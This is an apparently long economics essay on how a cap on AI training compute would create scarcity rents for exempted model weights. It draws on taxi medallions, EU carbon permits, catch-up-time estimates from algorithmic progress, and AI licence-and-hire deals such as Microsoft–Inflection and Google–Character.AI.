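Stavins thinks politics explains why these rules are so common. Existing firms want barriers against newcomers, and environmental groups want strict standards for new factories. Legislators can put the cost on factories that don't exist yet and so employ no voters. Firms with no plans to expand gain the most, because the rule raises their competitors' costs but not their own. This fits the earlier conclusion that a cap would suit AI firms that have a good model today but poor prospects of building the next one.

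The clean-air rules made new power plants more expensive but did not forbid them. In the example, once electricity prices are high enough to repay the extra $198 million, somebody builds a new plant, and the rent on old plants stops growing. Under a training cap below the frontier, nobody could train another model of the exempted size at any price, so the cost of building one would not limit the rent on exempted weights.

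### Windfalls from free carbon permits

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, also gave existing firms a valuable right. Each allowance lets its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. In the first three years the EU issued more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, almost all of them free, and power companies received about 60 per cent.

Carbon permits raise the price of electricity even when power companies get them for free, as Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) explain in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*. A coal plant emits about 0.85 tonnes of CO2 for each megawatt-hour of electricity. If a permit for one tonne sells for €20, producing that megawatt-hour uses up permits that the company could have sold for €17. The company will therefore run the plant only if the price of electricity covers the €17 as well as the coal.

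If coal plants set the market price, the price of all electricity rises by €17. A coal company that got all its permits free keeps the full €17. A gas plant emits only 0.48 tonnes, so it would gain €7.40 even if it had to buy its permits. A nuclear plant, which needs no permits, would gain the full €17.

Sijm and colleagues estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60 and 100 per cent of the cost of permits. At 60 per cent, the coal company in the example still gains €10.20. The estimate is rough because they assumed that only fuel and permit costs moved electricity prices in 2005, but prices kept climbing late that year while permit costs were fairly stable. Still, the companies would have made a windfall at any pass-through rate in this range.

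Governments gave large polluters free permits to win their support, so that the new market wouldn't reduce their profits. The market raised those profits instead, and customers got no discount as a result. Customers of an exempted AI model shouldn't expect a discount just because its owner got the exemption free.

The EU ended most of this windfall while keeping the cap. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* says that power plants have usually had to buy their permits since 2013. REKK's *The temporary exemption of the electricity sector under the third EU ETS* (2013) says the Commission expected auctions to eliminate the plants' windfall. Heavy industry benefited for longer. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system* reports that metals, minerals, chemicals and paper firms often received more permits than they needed and made large profits from the surplus.

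The EU's free allocation of permits was easier to undo partly because the EU set the rules for a few years at a time. A company could sell the permits it had, but not a permanent right to free ones. New York's medallions never expired, which made the taxi quota much harder to undo.

### Tullock's trap

The economist Gordon Tullock described this difficulty in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), which set out to explain why government schemes to help an industry so often seem to leave the people in it no better off. When a scheme begins, the people already in the industry gain. That gain then becomes part of the price of entry. Later arrivals pay that price and earn only a normal return, but they lose heavily if the government ends the scheme.

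If a taxi medallion earns $37,000 a year and sells for $370,000, someone who received it free can sell it and retire with the money. The buyer earns 10 per cent a year, about what another investment of similar risk might return. Passengers go on paying higher fares, although the person who gained from them has left the industry. If the city then abolished the quota, the buyer would lose $370,000, even though the windfall went to the original owner.

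Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that New York could no longer deregulate its taxi trade, because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their cabs. Phasing out the quota would not help much either, since few people want to buy something that is certain to lose value. Dublin partly solved this problem by giving new licences to established operators when it needed more taxis. The operators could sell these licences to newcomers and so recover some of what they lost.

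Ten years later, the apps did most of what Kay thought politically impossible without the city abolishing the quota, and the owners bore the loss. A group of owners and lenders sued, arguing among other things that the city had in effect taken their property. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2018 (*Progressive Credit Union v. City of New York*, Justia). The city later provided debt relief for some owners.

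Whether such owners deserve compensation depends partly on what they paid. Cato Institute's *Should taxi medallion owners be compensated* begins by noting that a risk-free medallion would cost as much as leasing one for ever. If a medallion costs less, the difference may be the buyer's reward for taking the risk that the rules will change. In the earlier example of exempted weights, a 10 per cent yearly chance of repeal lowered the price from $8 billion to $5.7 billion. A buyer who got that $2.3 billion discount and was later compensated for repeal would be paid twice. Someone who bought a medallion in 2004, when the return from leases was 11.8 per cent, may have received such a discount, but someone who bought in 2013, when it was 3.4 per cent, clearly did not.

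Model weights could create the same trap even if nobody sold a model. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade on the stock market, so soon after a cap became law, their price would include any rent investors expected from Google's models. New shareholders, many of them pension savers with an index fund, would pay that price. If a government later lifted the cap or taxed the exempted models heavily, they would lose money despite never having received the windfall. An exemption with a published end date would avoid much of this, since nobody would knowingly pay for income beyond that date.

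A later paper, *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock 1986), describes a case even closer to a training cap. Tullock argued that the first graduates of South Carolina's state university profited because degrees were rare, and that this advantage disappeared as more people earned them. Closing the university would then have benefited existing graduates again, he argued, because the supply of graduates would have begun to shrink. He thought this was almost unique among government programmes, since ending one normally hurts the people it serves. A training cap would also stop new supply and reward those who already had the asset. But Tullock's graduates would have waited decades for their rivals to retire, while the owners of exempted models would benefit as soon as better models stopped arriving.

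| | Taxi medallions | Spectrum licences | Exempted power plants | Exempted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Cars that may take street hails | Frequencies in each area | Plants old enough to escape the rules for new ones | Models trained above the cap before it took effect |
| Is use rival? | Yes, one car per medallion | Yes, because of interference | Yes, each plant has a fixed capacity | No, copies can run at the same time if there are enough chips |
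| Can the right be sold? | Yes | Yes, with the regulator's approval | Yes, with the plant | Probably, if the exemption passes to the buyer |
| Substitutes | Cars ordered by app | More masts, better radios, other frequencies | New plants that meet the rules | Smaller lawful models and free exempted ones |
| How the rent ended or could end | Apps entered outside the quota | Regulators release more spectrum, or technology reduces the need for it | Plants wear out, or old and new plants come under one emissions cap | Lawful models catch up, an owner releases its weights, or the government lifts the cap |

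## How long an existing model would keep its advantage

New York's taxi medallions lost most of their value while the quota was still in force, because passengers found a service outside it that was nearly as good. Models trained within a cap could reduce the value of exempted weights in the same way. The earlier valuation assumed that an exempted model's advantage would fade by 15 per cent a year, but that was only a guess. A better estimate would depend on how far the cap lies below the compute used to train the exempted model, and on how fast developers learn to train better models with the same amount of compute.

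### How quickly models lose value today

Without a cap, the price of a given level of ability falls fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 70 per cent a year. An owner who keeps selling an unchanged model has to lower its price to match the market. The owner's profit may fall somewhat more slowly, because cheaper chips and better software also make the old model cheaper to run.

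A model may therefore leave the market before it has repaid its development costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* finds that GPT-5 and the models OpenAI sold with it brought in more than they cost to run. Given enough time, that surplus would pay for the research behind them, but a rival's better product can force a developer to replace its models first. The $300 million model in the first example breaks even after two years at $150 million a year, so an owner who has to replace it after 18 months is $75 million short. A cap would help the owner simply by letting the model stay on sale longer.

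The blog post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* attributes the losses to growth instead. With a gross margin of 50 per cent, a firm that uses half its chips to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can use for research and training. But if the firm expects to need three times as many chips next year, and wants to use as many for research now as it will use for customers then, it needs one and a half times its current total for research alone. If growth stopped, the firm's revenue would cover its costs. A strict cap might well stop growth, and AI companies could then become profitable even if their weights earned no scarcity rent.

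The best open-weight models currently trail the best closed models by about four months, and Epoch AI describes the lag as roughly constant. That lag isn't a good guide to a capped market, because developers of open models are now free to use as much compute as they can afford. If a cap were set below the compute used to train the leading models, these developers would have to match those models with far less.

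### A formula for catch-up time

Suppose an exempted model took R times as much compute as the cap allows. A developer who trains a new model at the cap with the same methods gets something weaker. But methods improve, and each year the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g. After t years, a training run at the cap achieves what would once have taken g^t times as much compute. The new model matches the exempted one when g^t equals R. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time in years:

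T = ln(R) / ln(g)

A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have an R of 300 under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If g is 3, T is then about 5.2 years. If g is 2, T rises to 8.2 years. With R at 10 and g at 3, T is about 2.1 years.

A stricter cap prolongs the advantage less than one might expect. At a g of 3, each tenfold cut in the cap adds 2.1 years to T, whether it takes R from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Cheaper chips don't affect T, because the cap is set in FLOP, not dollars. They only lower the cost of a training run of the permitted size.

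T is counted from when the exempted model's methods were current, which may be long before the cap. Grok 4, at 500 times the draft treaty's limit, has a T of 5.7 years at a g of 3. If the treaty took effect two years after Grok 4's training, the model would keep its advantage for another 3.7 years. DeepSeek-V3 is only three times above the limit, so its T is one year. It came out at the end of 2024, so by this calculation a developer could already match it within the limit. The draft treaty would exempt dozens of models like DeepSeek-V3, and those exemptions would be worth nothing.

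The formula also assumes that the exempted model's owner used its compute well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. OpenAI probably already had better methods than xAI, since a fivefold gain in one month would imply a g of 5^12, or about 240 million a year. If an efficient developer could have built Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, Grok 4's effective R is 100 instead of 500, and its T falls to 4.2 years.

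### How fast training becomes more efficient

Scher and colleagues use a g of 3 in the draft treaty. The figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 how much pretraining compute language models needed between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two similar figures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, and another team got about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

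These estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. Ho, who wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress*, now guesses about 10 when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His survey of the literature found error bars running from 1.1 to 300. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress over long periods. His own 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. One critic estimates that this assumption could have made the paper's estimate up to nine times too high.

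Scher has also moved well away from the treaty's figure. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), he grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index combining ten benchmarks. For each level of ability, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute required fell. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. His overall guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

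This kind of measurement is more relevant to catching up because it shows how soon somebody can repeat a known result with less compute, while much of the older work measures how far better methods push the frontier. But the slopes for individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which reduces confidence in the estimate. One critic suspected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models known for using compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic conceded that point but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models may have had more practice on the benchmarks.

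The same critic nevertheless expected that within a year somebody would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a third of the draft treaty's limit. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp itself took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times the limit.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they use more computation on each answer. A new model that matches an exempted model's ability this way costs more to run, so the exempted model's owner could charge a premium equal to the difference in running cost.

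At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a g of 1.6 when data and model size stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small experiments to an average g of about 2.1 between 2012 and 2023.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Basis | Catch-up time if R = 10 | Catch-up time if R = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
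| 1.6 | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*: data and model size fixed | 4.9 years | 12.1 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues: extrapolated from small experiments | 3.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues: figure used in the draft treaty | 2.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI: best guess, including post-training | 1.0 year | 2.5 years |
| 20 | Scher's later guess for catching up | 0.8 years | 1.9 years |

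Ho's 80 per cent interval alone puts T between 1.5 and 8.2 years for an R of 300. A buyer of exempted weights would therefore be paying for an advantage that might last less than two years or more than eight.

A developer could also train on the exempted model's answers. Epoch AI thinks this might reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A fivefold reduction would shorten T by about a year and a half if g is 3.

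### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the figures in the table come from years when developers were using more compute each year. A cap would stop that growth, and progress might slow as a result.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one, and they estimate that it would need 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better activation functions and ways of encoding word order, gave a small saving in compute that stayed about the same at every scale.

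They then extrapolated to 2023 and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since the LSTM. Two changes that matter more at larger sizes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have been the growing benefit of these two as compute budgets rose. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

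A newcomer stuck at a cap would get a fixed gain from an existing invention of this sort. The transformer, for example, would give a run of 10^24 FLOP the same advantage next year as it does today. Only new inventions or better data would move the newcomer forward. New inventions might also be harder to find, since a method that works very well at 10^26 FLOP can look useless at 10^23, and nobody would be allowed to try it at 10^26. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that even DeepSeek-V3, the usual example of doing more with less compute, relied most on innovations that work best at scale.

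There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training, and Ho suspects that better data explains much of recent progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. He also notes that models improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This is fairly direct evidence that g stays well above 1 when compute does not grow, although those developers were free to run large experiments.

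AI could speed up the search for better methods. If laboratories automated their research, rivals might use exempted models to find algorithms that made those models obsolete. Ho gives a 15 per cent chance that automated research will raise efficiency 100,000-fold in a single year. At that rate, an R of 300 would last about six months. He thinks this is unlikely because the shortage of compute would probably hold research back, and a cap would make the shortage worse.

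### What a shrinking lead is worth

T marks the point at which a lawful model draws level. Customers may stop paying for the difference much earlier.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training a system to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same improvements let the biggest spenders get better performance for their money. The leaders therefore normally stay ahead while everyone behind them advances.

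This changes when a task has a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra spending can't improve much on that. The leaders stop improving at such a task, but the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up.

Pilz and colleagues' account partly fits a cap with an exemption, because such a cap would also stop the leaders. But further ability is useless beyond the ceiling they describe, while under a legal ceiling it would still be useful but unavailable. A model that finds software flaws no other model can find would remain valuable until a lawful model could find them too. Their basic model also measures budgets in dollars, so smaller developers gain from cheaper chips, and it assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time. They relax the second assumption because leading laboratories increasingly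 keep their methods secret.

They add two cases in which a leader does better than its performance suggests. In trading or litigation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal, which would keep the rent on weights high until shortly before T. A leader that has built its model into products people already use may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. That advantage would outlast T, but it belongs to whoever owns the products.

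Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that cheap models will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones even if the leaders never stop spending. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware that improves 1.4-fold. They measure performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, using this published relation between loss (L) and compute (C):

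L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove. The other term shrinks more and more slowly as C grows, so the leader gains less and less from extra compute. The gap between the two developers widens at first, then closes.

The same equation can show how a lead would shrink under a cap. At the draft treaty's limit, a new model starts with a loss about 0.12 higher than that of an exempted model with 300 times the compute. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the gap shrinks by nearly half after two years, to about 0.064, and by four fifths after four, to about 0.023. It reaches zero after five and a half years. If customers valued loss directly, the rent would fall fastest at the beginning, when a buyer of the weights had the most money left to recover.

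Customers pay for useful abilities rather than low loss, and the evidence that those abilities converge is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had narrowed the gap with the best models on a test of general knowledge. When they compared models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They also doubt that their reasoning holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, which now include most frontier models.

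The paper probably overstates how quickly others would catch up under a legal cap in one respect. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, but a factor of 1.4 of that comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't help under a FLOP limit. The paper also understates the speed of catching up, because its leader keeps growing and an exempted model does not.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept in a sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that the result depends on what customers want. The gap must eventually close on a measure of performance with an upper bound, such as a percentage score on a test, but the leader may stay ahead for ever on one without a bound, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete. In their example, a programmer who checks the model's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between will gradually stop noticing the difference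 between a cheap model and an expensive one. A programmer who wants to hand over the longest job possible will still notice it.

On one common estimate, it takes about 90 times as much compute to halve a model's error rate. An exempted model with an R of 300 would then make about two fifths as many errors as a new model at the cap. If the exempted model got 1 per cent of steps wrong, the new one would get 2.4 per cent wrong. That difference would hardly matter on a job with a single step. On a job with 50 steps that must all go right, the exempted model would succeed 61 per cent of the time and the new one 30 per cent, assuming that errors are independent. After two years at a g of 3, a new model at the cap would succeed 42 per cent of the time. The rent would therefore last longest on long, unsupervised work.

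Even the second programmer's lead would end, though. In Fogelson and colleagues' analysis, a gap is permanent only if the leader keeps increasing its compute, which nobody could do under a cap. They describe compute controls as a delay for many purposes, provided the restricted side keeps making some progress. They also warn that secret algorithms could slow the followers considerably. An owner of exempted weights would have a strong reason to keep its methods secret. Under Plan A, algorithms would be published, which would remove that advantage.

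*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) is the closest published account of an industry that has stopped scaling. Caputo wrote it after several leading laboratories had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs, perhaps because they were short of good data. He expected that if pretraining had reached its limit, more developers would catch up with the leaders. The leaders would need fewer of the best training chips, so the chips would get cheaper and newcomers could afford to train equally good models. Some researchers would also leave the big firms to start their own.

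Caputo pointed out that the top models had clustered around the level of GPT-4. The top models have since moved well past it, so overall progress did not stall as it does in his scenario. His argument also concerns a technical ceiling, which any developer is free to reach. It would apply to a legal cap set at the frontier, where anyone could train a model as good as the best existing one. If the cap were below the frontier, new models would cluster at the cap, and the exempted models would stay ahead of them until algorithms improved. Many firms competing only on efficiency might improve those algorithms quickly. Caputo expected any ceiling to be temporary, because developers would look for other ways to spend money on making models more capable, such as using more computation on each answer or automating research.

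### When the old model improves as well

So far the exempted model has stood still. If its owner may keep post-training it, the newcomer is chasing a moving target. Suppose post-training improves the old model each year by as much as an h-fold increase in its compute would. The new model then has to cover R × h^t instead of R, and the formula becomes:

T = ln(R) / (ln(g) − ln(h))

With an R of 300 and a g of 3, an h of 1.5 raises T from 5.2 to 8.2 years, and an h of 2 raises it to about 14 years. If h is as large as g, the new model never catches up.

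Post-training can produce gains of this size. Ho's survey includes estimates that single post-training techniques improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The first reasoning models gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 took less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. There is too little public data to say how long such gains can continue for a model whose pretraining is finished.

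The law could let only one side use these gains. A new technique worth a tenfold increase in compute would leave T unchanged if both the owner and the newcomer could use it fully. If the technique needed more than the 10^23 FLOP that the draft treaty allows for each post-training run of an old model, but fit within the 10^24 allowed for a new one, only the newcomer would benefit, and T would fall by 2.1 years at a g of 3. If it worked only on models larger than the cap allows, only the owner would benefit, and T would rise by the same amount.

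So the limit on post-training is the one part of the draft treaty that clearly works against owners of exempted models.

### Restrictions on research

The draft treaty also restricts research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this and that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think a cap fails without it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the cap and the monitoring of chips both become three times weaker each year, because ever smaller clusters would be dangerous. Eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden breakthroughs than about the steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention could come with little warning.

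They propose to enforce the restrictions through interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection and intelligence work. They consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The approved list of training methods would also help enforce the restrictions.

These rules are for safety, but they would also protect the owners of existing models. A government that wants a cap to keep working has to hold g down, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. If the restrictions reduced g from 3 to 1.2, a model with an R of 300 would keep its advantage for about 31 years instead of 5. Even a model with an R of 10 would keep it for more than 12 years. Scher and colleagues say the agreement might have to last for decades, which is roughly as long as these advantages would last.

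Regulators could instead leave research alone and keep lowering the cap. If g is 3 and they cut the cap by a factor of three every year, R grows as fast as newcomers improve, and they never catch up. Either way, the more effectively the cap holds back new models, the longer the exempted models stay ahead. Caputo warns in general terms that artificial bottlenecks in AI development could concentrate the industry and invite rent-seeking. In this case, the owners of exempted models wouldn't need to lobby for the bottleneck, because people worried about extinction would already be lobbying for it.

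The restrictions might not fully protect existing models. If better data has driven much of recent progress, a developer could still narrow the gap by using approved methods on better data, unless inspectors policed data too. The restrictions would also limit what owners could do to their own models, so both g and h would fall. The old models would then keep their lead without getting much better, and customers would have less reason to pay more for them each year.

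For the advantage to last, the rules would also have to apply nearly everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A foreign developer outside the cap could use more compute, so T would not apply to it. An exemption from a US-only cap might therefore protect its owner for only about half a year, unless the government also kept foreign models out of its market.

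## What buyers paid for in AI licensing deals

To judge whether a cap could make model weights worth billions, it helps to know what they sell for now. Since 2024, several large technology companies have paid start-ups large sums for what they described as licences to AI models. Google, for example, reportedly paid $2.7 billion to Character.AI, a chatbot company that had raised less than $200 million from investors. If the payment was really for a licence, it suggests that weights are already very valuable.

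Most of these deals were licence-and-hire deals, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. One payment can cover a copy of the weights, the people who trained them, the consent of the start-up's investors and protection from lawsuits. Only the amount paid for the weights is relevant to scarcity rents. The buyers haven't published that amount, but what each side did with the models afterwards gives a fair idea of how much the weights mattered.

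### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both formerly of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. The company trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot meant as a sympathetic companion. On 7 March 2024 it released a new model, Inflection-2.5. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues. Fridman (2026), in a law review article, reports that nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left and that Microsoft paid $650 million.

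*Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) divides Microsoft's $650 million payment to Inflection into $620 million for the right to use Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue Microsoft for poaching Inflection's staff. Microsoft bought the two together, so the 95 per cent assigned to the models doesn't show what the models alone were worth to it. If the companies had instead assigned $300 million to the licence and $350 million to the promise, Microsoft would have spent the same amount and received the same things.

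Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether the deal amounted to a merger. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes the package. Besides the job offers, the licence and the promise not to sue, Microsoft gave Inflection a larger line of credit, lent it engineers for a transition period and gained access to computing clusters. The CMA removed all the prices from the published decision, so the $620 million and $30 million figures come only from press reports.

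The licence covered Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement. A buyer under a cap would similarly get a fixed model with no successor on the way. Inflection's model was less than two weeks old, so if Microsoft wanted the weights for their own sake, this was a good time to get them.

Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that the people it hired from Inflection could use their know-how without the risk of litigation. It already had its own assistant, Copilot, and had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. If, for example, an engineer had worked out a better way to clean training data at Inflection and then wrote similar code at Microsoft, Inflection could claim that Microsoft was using its property, and a court might take years to decide. A licence to everything Inflection owned would settle the matter in advance. Microsoft would have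 needed the licence for this purpose even if it never used the model weights.

Microsoft had a reason to play the licence down, because it was trying to persuade the CMA that it had merely recruited some people. The CMA disagreed and decided that Microsoft had in effect taken over part of Inflection's business. It thought the licence helped the team carry on with its old plans inside Microsoft, but that the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as a business without any licence. The CMA wrote that technology in this field can quickly become obsolete, and that existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay valuable in a competitive product unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing it.

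So a regulator and a company that disagreed about the law both thought the technology was worth little without the people.

The promise not to sue mattered more than its $30 million price suggests. The CMA found that Microsoft made it a condition of the job offers. Both Inflection and its shareholders had to agree to it, which gave the shareholders a chance to hold out for money. The founders probably wanted the investors to be satisfied too. Haekens notes that people who leave a start-up often want to stay on good terms with its venture capitalists, in case they need money for another one.

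Inflection's investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in. It isn't clear where all of this money came from, since the company had raised more than $1 billion, which is more than the licence fee. Inflection may have had cash left over, or Microsoft, itself an investor, may not have taken a share. The deal still looks more like a refund to investors than a sale of something scarce, because they had valued Inflection at $4 billion, about six times what Microsoft paid.

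### What Inflection did with its weights

Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned its models and could license them to anyone. Inflection announced that it would sell access to Inflection-2.5 through licensing partnerships and an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The new staff needed help from the engineers Microsoft had lent back. In August 2024 Inflection limited free use of Pi to relieve strain on its chips. Haekens reports that the company now mainly licenses its technology to other firms.

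The weights could therefore earn something without the people who made them, though probably not much. The CMA asked potential business customers about Inflection's models. One couldn't identify anything that made them stand out. Another had considered testing them but thought rivals were improving faster and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could all offer a similar personality. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had less than 5 per cent of British visits to chatbots in the month before the deal.

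Inflection was one of the twelve owners in Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP. If a government had imposed a cap at that level in 2024, Inflection would have held an exemption that no newcomer could obtain. But the exemption would not have protected it from existing competitors, to which it was already losing. Its customers could still have gone to OpenAI or Google, whose models would also have been exempt.

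### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, left when the company declined to release it, and founded Character.AI in 2021. Character.AI trained its own models and let users talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and 30 of the roughly 130 employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's existing models.

Haekens gives the price as $2.7 billion. Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, an American Antitrust Institute working paper, reports that investors received about $88 a share. This was roughly 2.5 times the share price in a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $1 billion, which implies about $2.5 billion for the whole company. The money bought out the investors and funded a one-time payment to the remaining employees, who kept the restructured company.

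A fee for using a model would normally depend on how much the buyer expected to use it or earn from it. The price per share suggests that Google's fee was instead based on what the company's shareholders would accept, as if Google were buying the company.

Kazimirov reports that after the deal, Google put the engineers to work on Gemini, its family of models, and soon made Shazeer one of the project's technical leaders. Character.AI still owned the models that Google had licensed, but it stopped developing models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. According to Haekens, it didn't have the capital to train its own.

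The weights probably accounted for little of the $2.7 billion, because Character.AI was preparing to replace them with Llama. The company would have to pay for chips to run Llama, but it could download the model for free. Its users also came for the characters, which didn't depend on one particular set of weights.

If the buyers were paying only for people, Google paid about $84 million for each of the 32 it hired, and Microsoft paid about $9 million per person. Google may have paid more partly because it badly wanted Shazeer, and probably also because Character.AI's investors were giving up more. Character.AI had a large and enthusiastic audience, while Inflection was struggling to attract users, so Character.AI's investors could ask for a profit and Inflection's had to settle for roughly their money back.

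Kazimirov concludes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon used licences in these deals mainly to cash out venture capital investors, and had little interest in the technology itself. He infers this from what happened after the deals and has no internal documents that prove it. He also considers whether the buyers paid partly to remove a potential serious rival. He finds this more plausible for Google, which already competed with Character.AI and paid its investors a modest premium, than for Amazon. If this explanation is right, part of the price was for preventing competition, and that part should not count towards the value of the weights either.

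### Adept and Windsurf

Amazon's June 2024 deal with Adept shows that an AI licensing deal can be largely a way to hire staff. Adept was trying to build AI agents that could use software on a person's behalf, and had raised $414 million without releasing a product to the public. Amazon hired the remaining founders and about two thirds of the staff, and took a non-exclusive licence.

Haekens cites a newsletter for a licence fee of only $25 million, and a *New York Times* report that Amazon would pay at least $330 million in total. The second figure has the better source. The two seem to conflict, but both could be right if the licence fee was only part of the payment. In that case the fee made up about 8 per cent of the total, compared with 95 per cent at Inflection. Yet each buyer received much the same thing, a team and the right to use its technology. The size of the licence fee seems to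 have depended more on how the lawyers arranged the deal than on the quality of the models.

Adept's weights lost their value almost at once. Kazimirov writes that the company couldn't keep building agents because the models meant to power them had become obsolete, and that it would have to use an open model or rent one from Amazon. Amazon gave Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and his team a new laboratory, where they worked on Amazon's Nova models. Four people were left at Adept by August 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Haekens cites.

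In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, which made AI tools for programmers, and to hire its founders and core technical staff. About 250 employees stayed at Windsurf. Cognition, another AI start-up, then bought the company, which evidently still had value after Google's licence. Neither deal was a clean sale of weights, since Google's included hiring staff and Cognition's included a product and a workforce.

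| Deal | Reported payment | Money raised before | Who moved | What became of the start-up's technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Over $1 billion | Nearly all of about 70 staff | Inflection licenses it to other firms |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | At least $330 million | $414 million | Founders and two thirds of staff | Its models became obsolete |
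| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.5 to $2.7 billion | $193 million | Founders and 30 of about 130 staff | Character.AI turned to open models |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Not reported by Haekens | Founders and core technical staff | Cognition bought the company |

Inflection and Adept were falling behind their competitors when they made these deals, and Character.AI could no longer afford to compete. A firm whose weights were far ahead of everyone else's would have had much less reason to let a buyer hire its staff. The deals are therefore good evidence that second-rate weights sell for little on their own, but we can't infer from them what the best weights would sell for.

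### Apple rents Gemini without its makers

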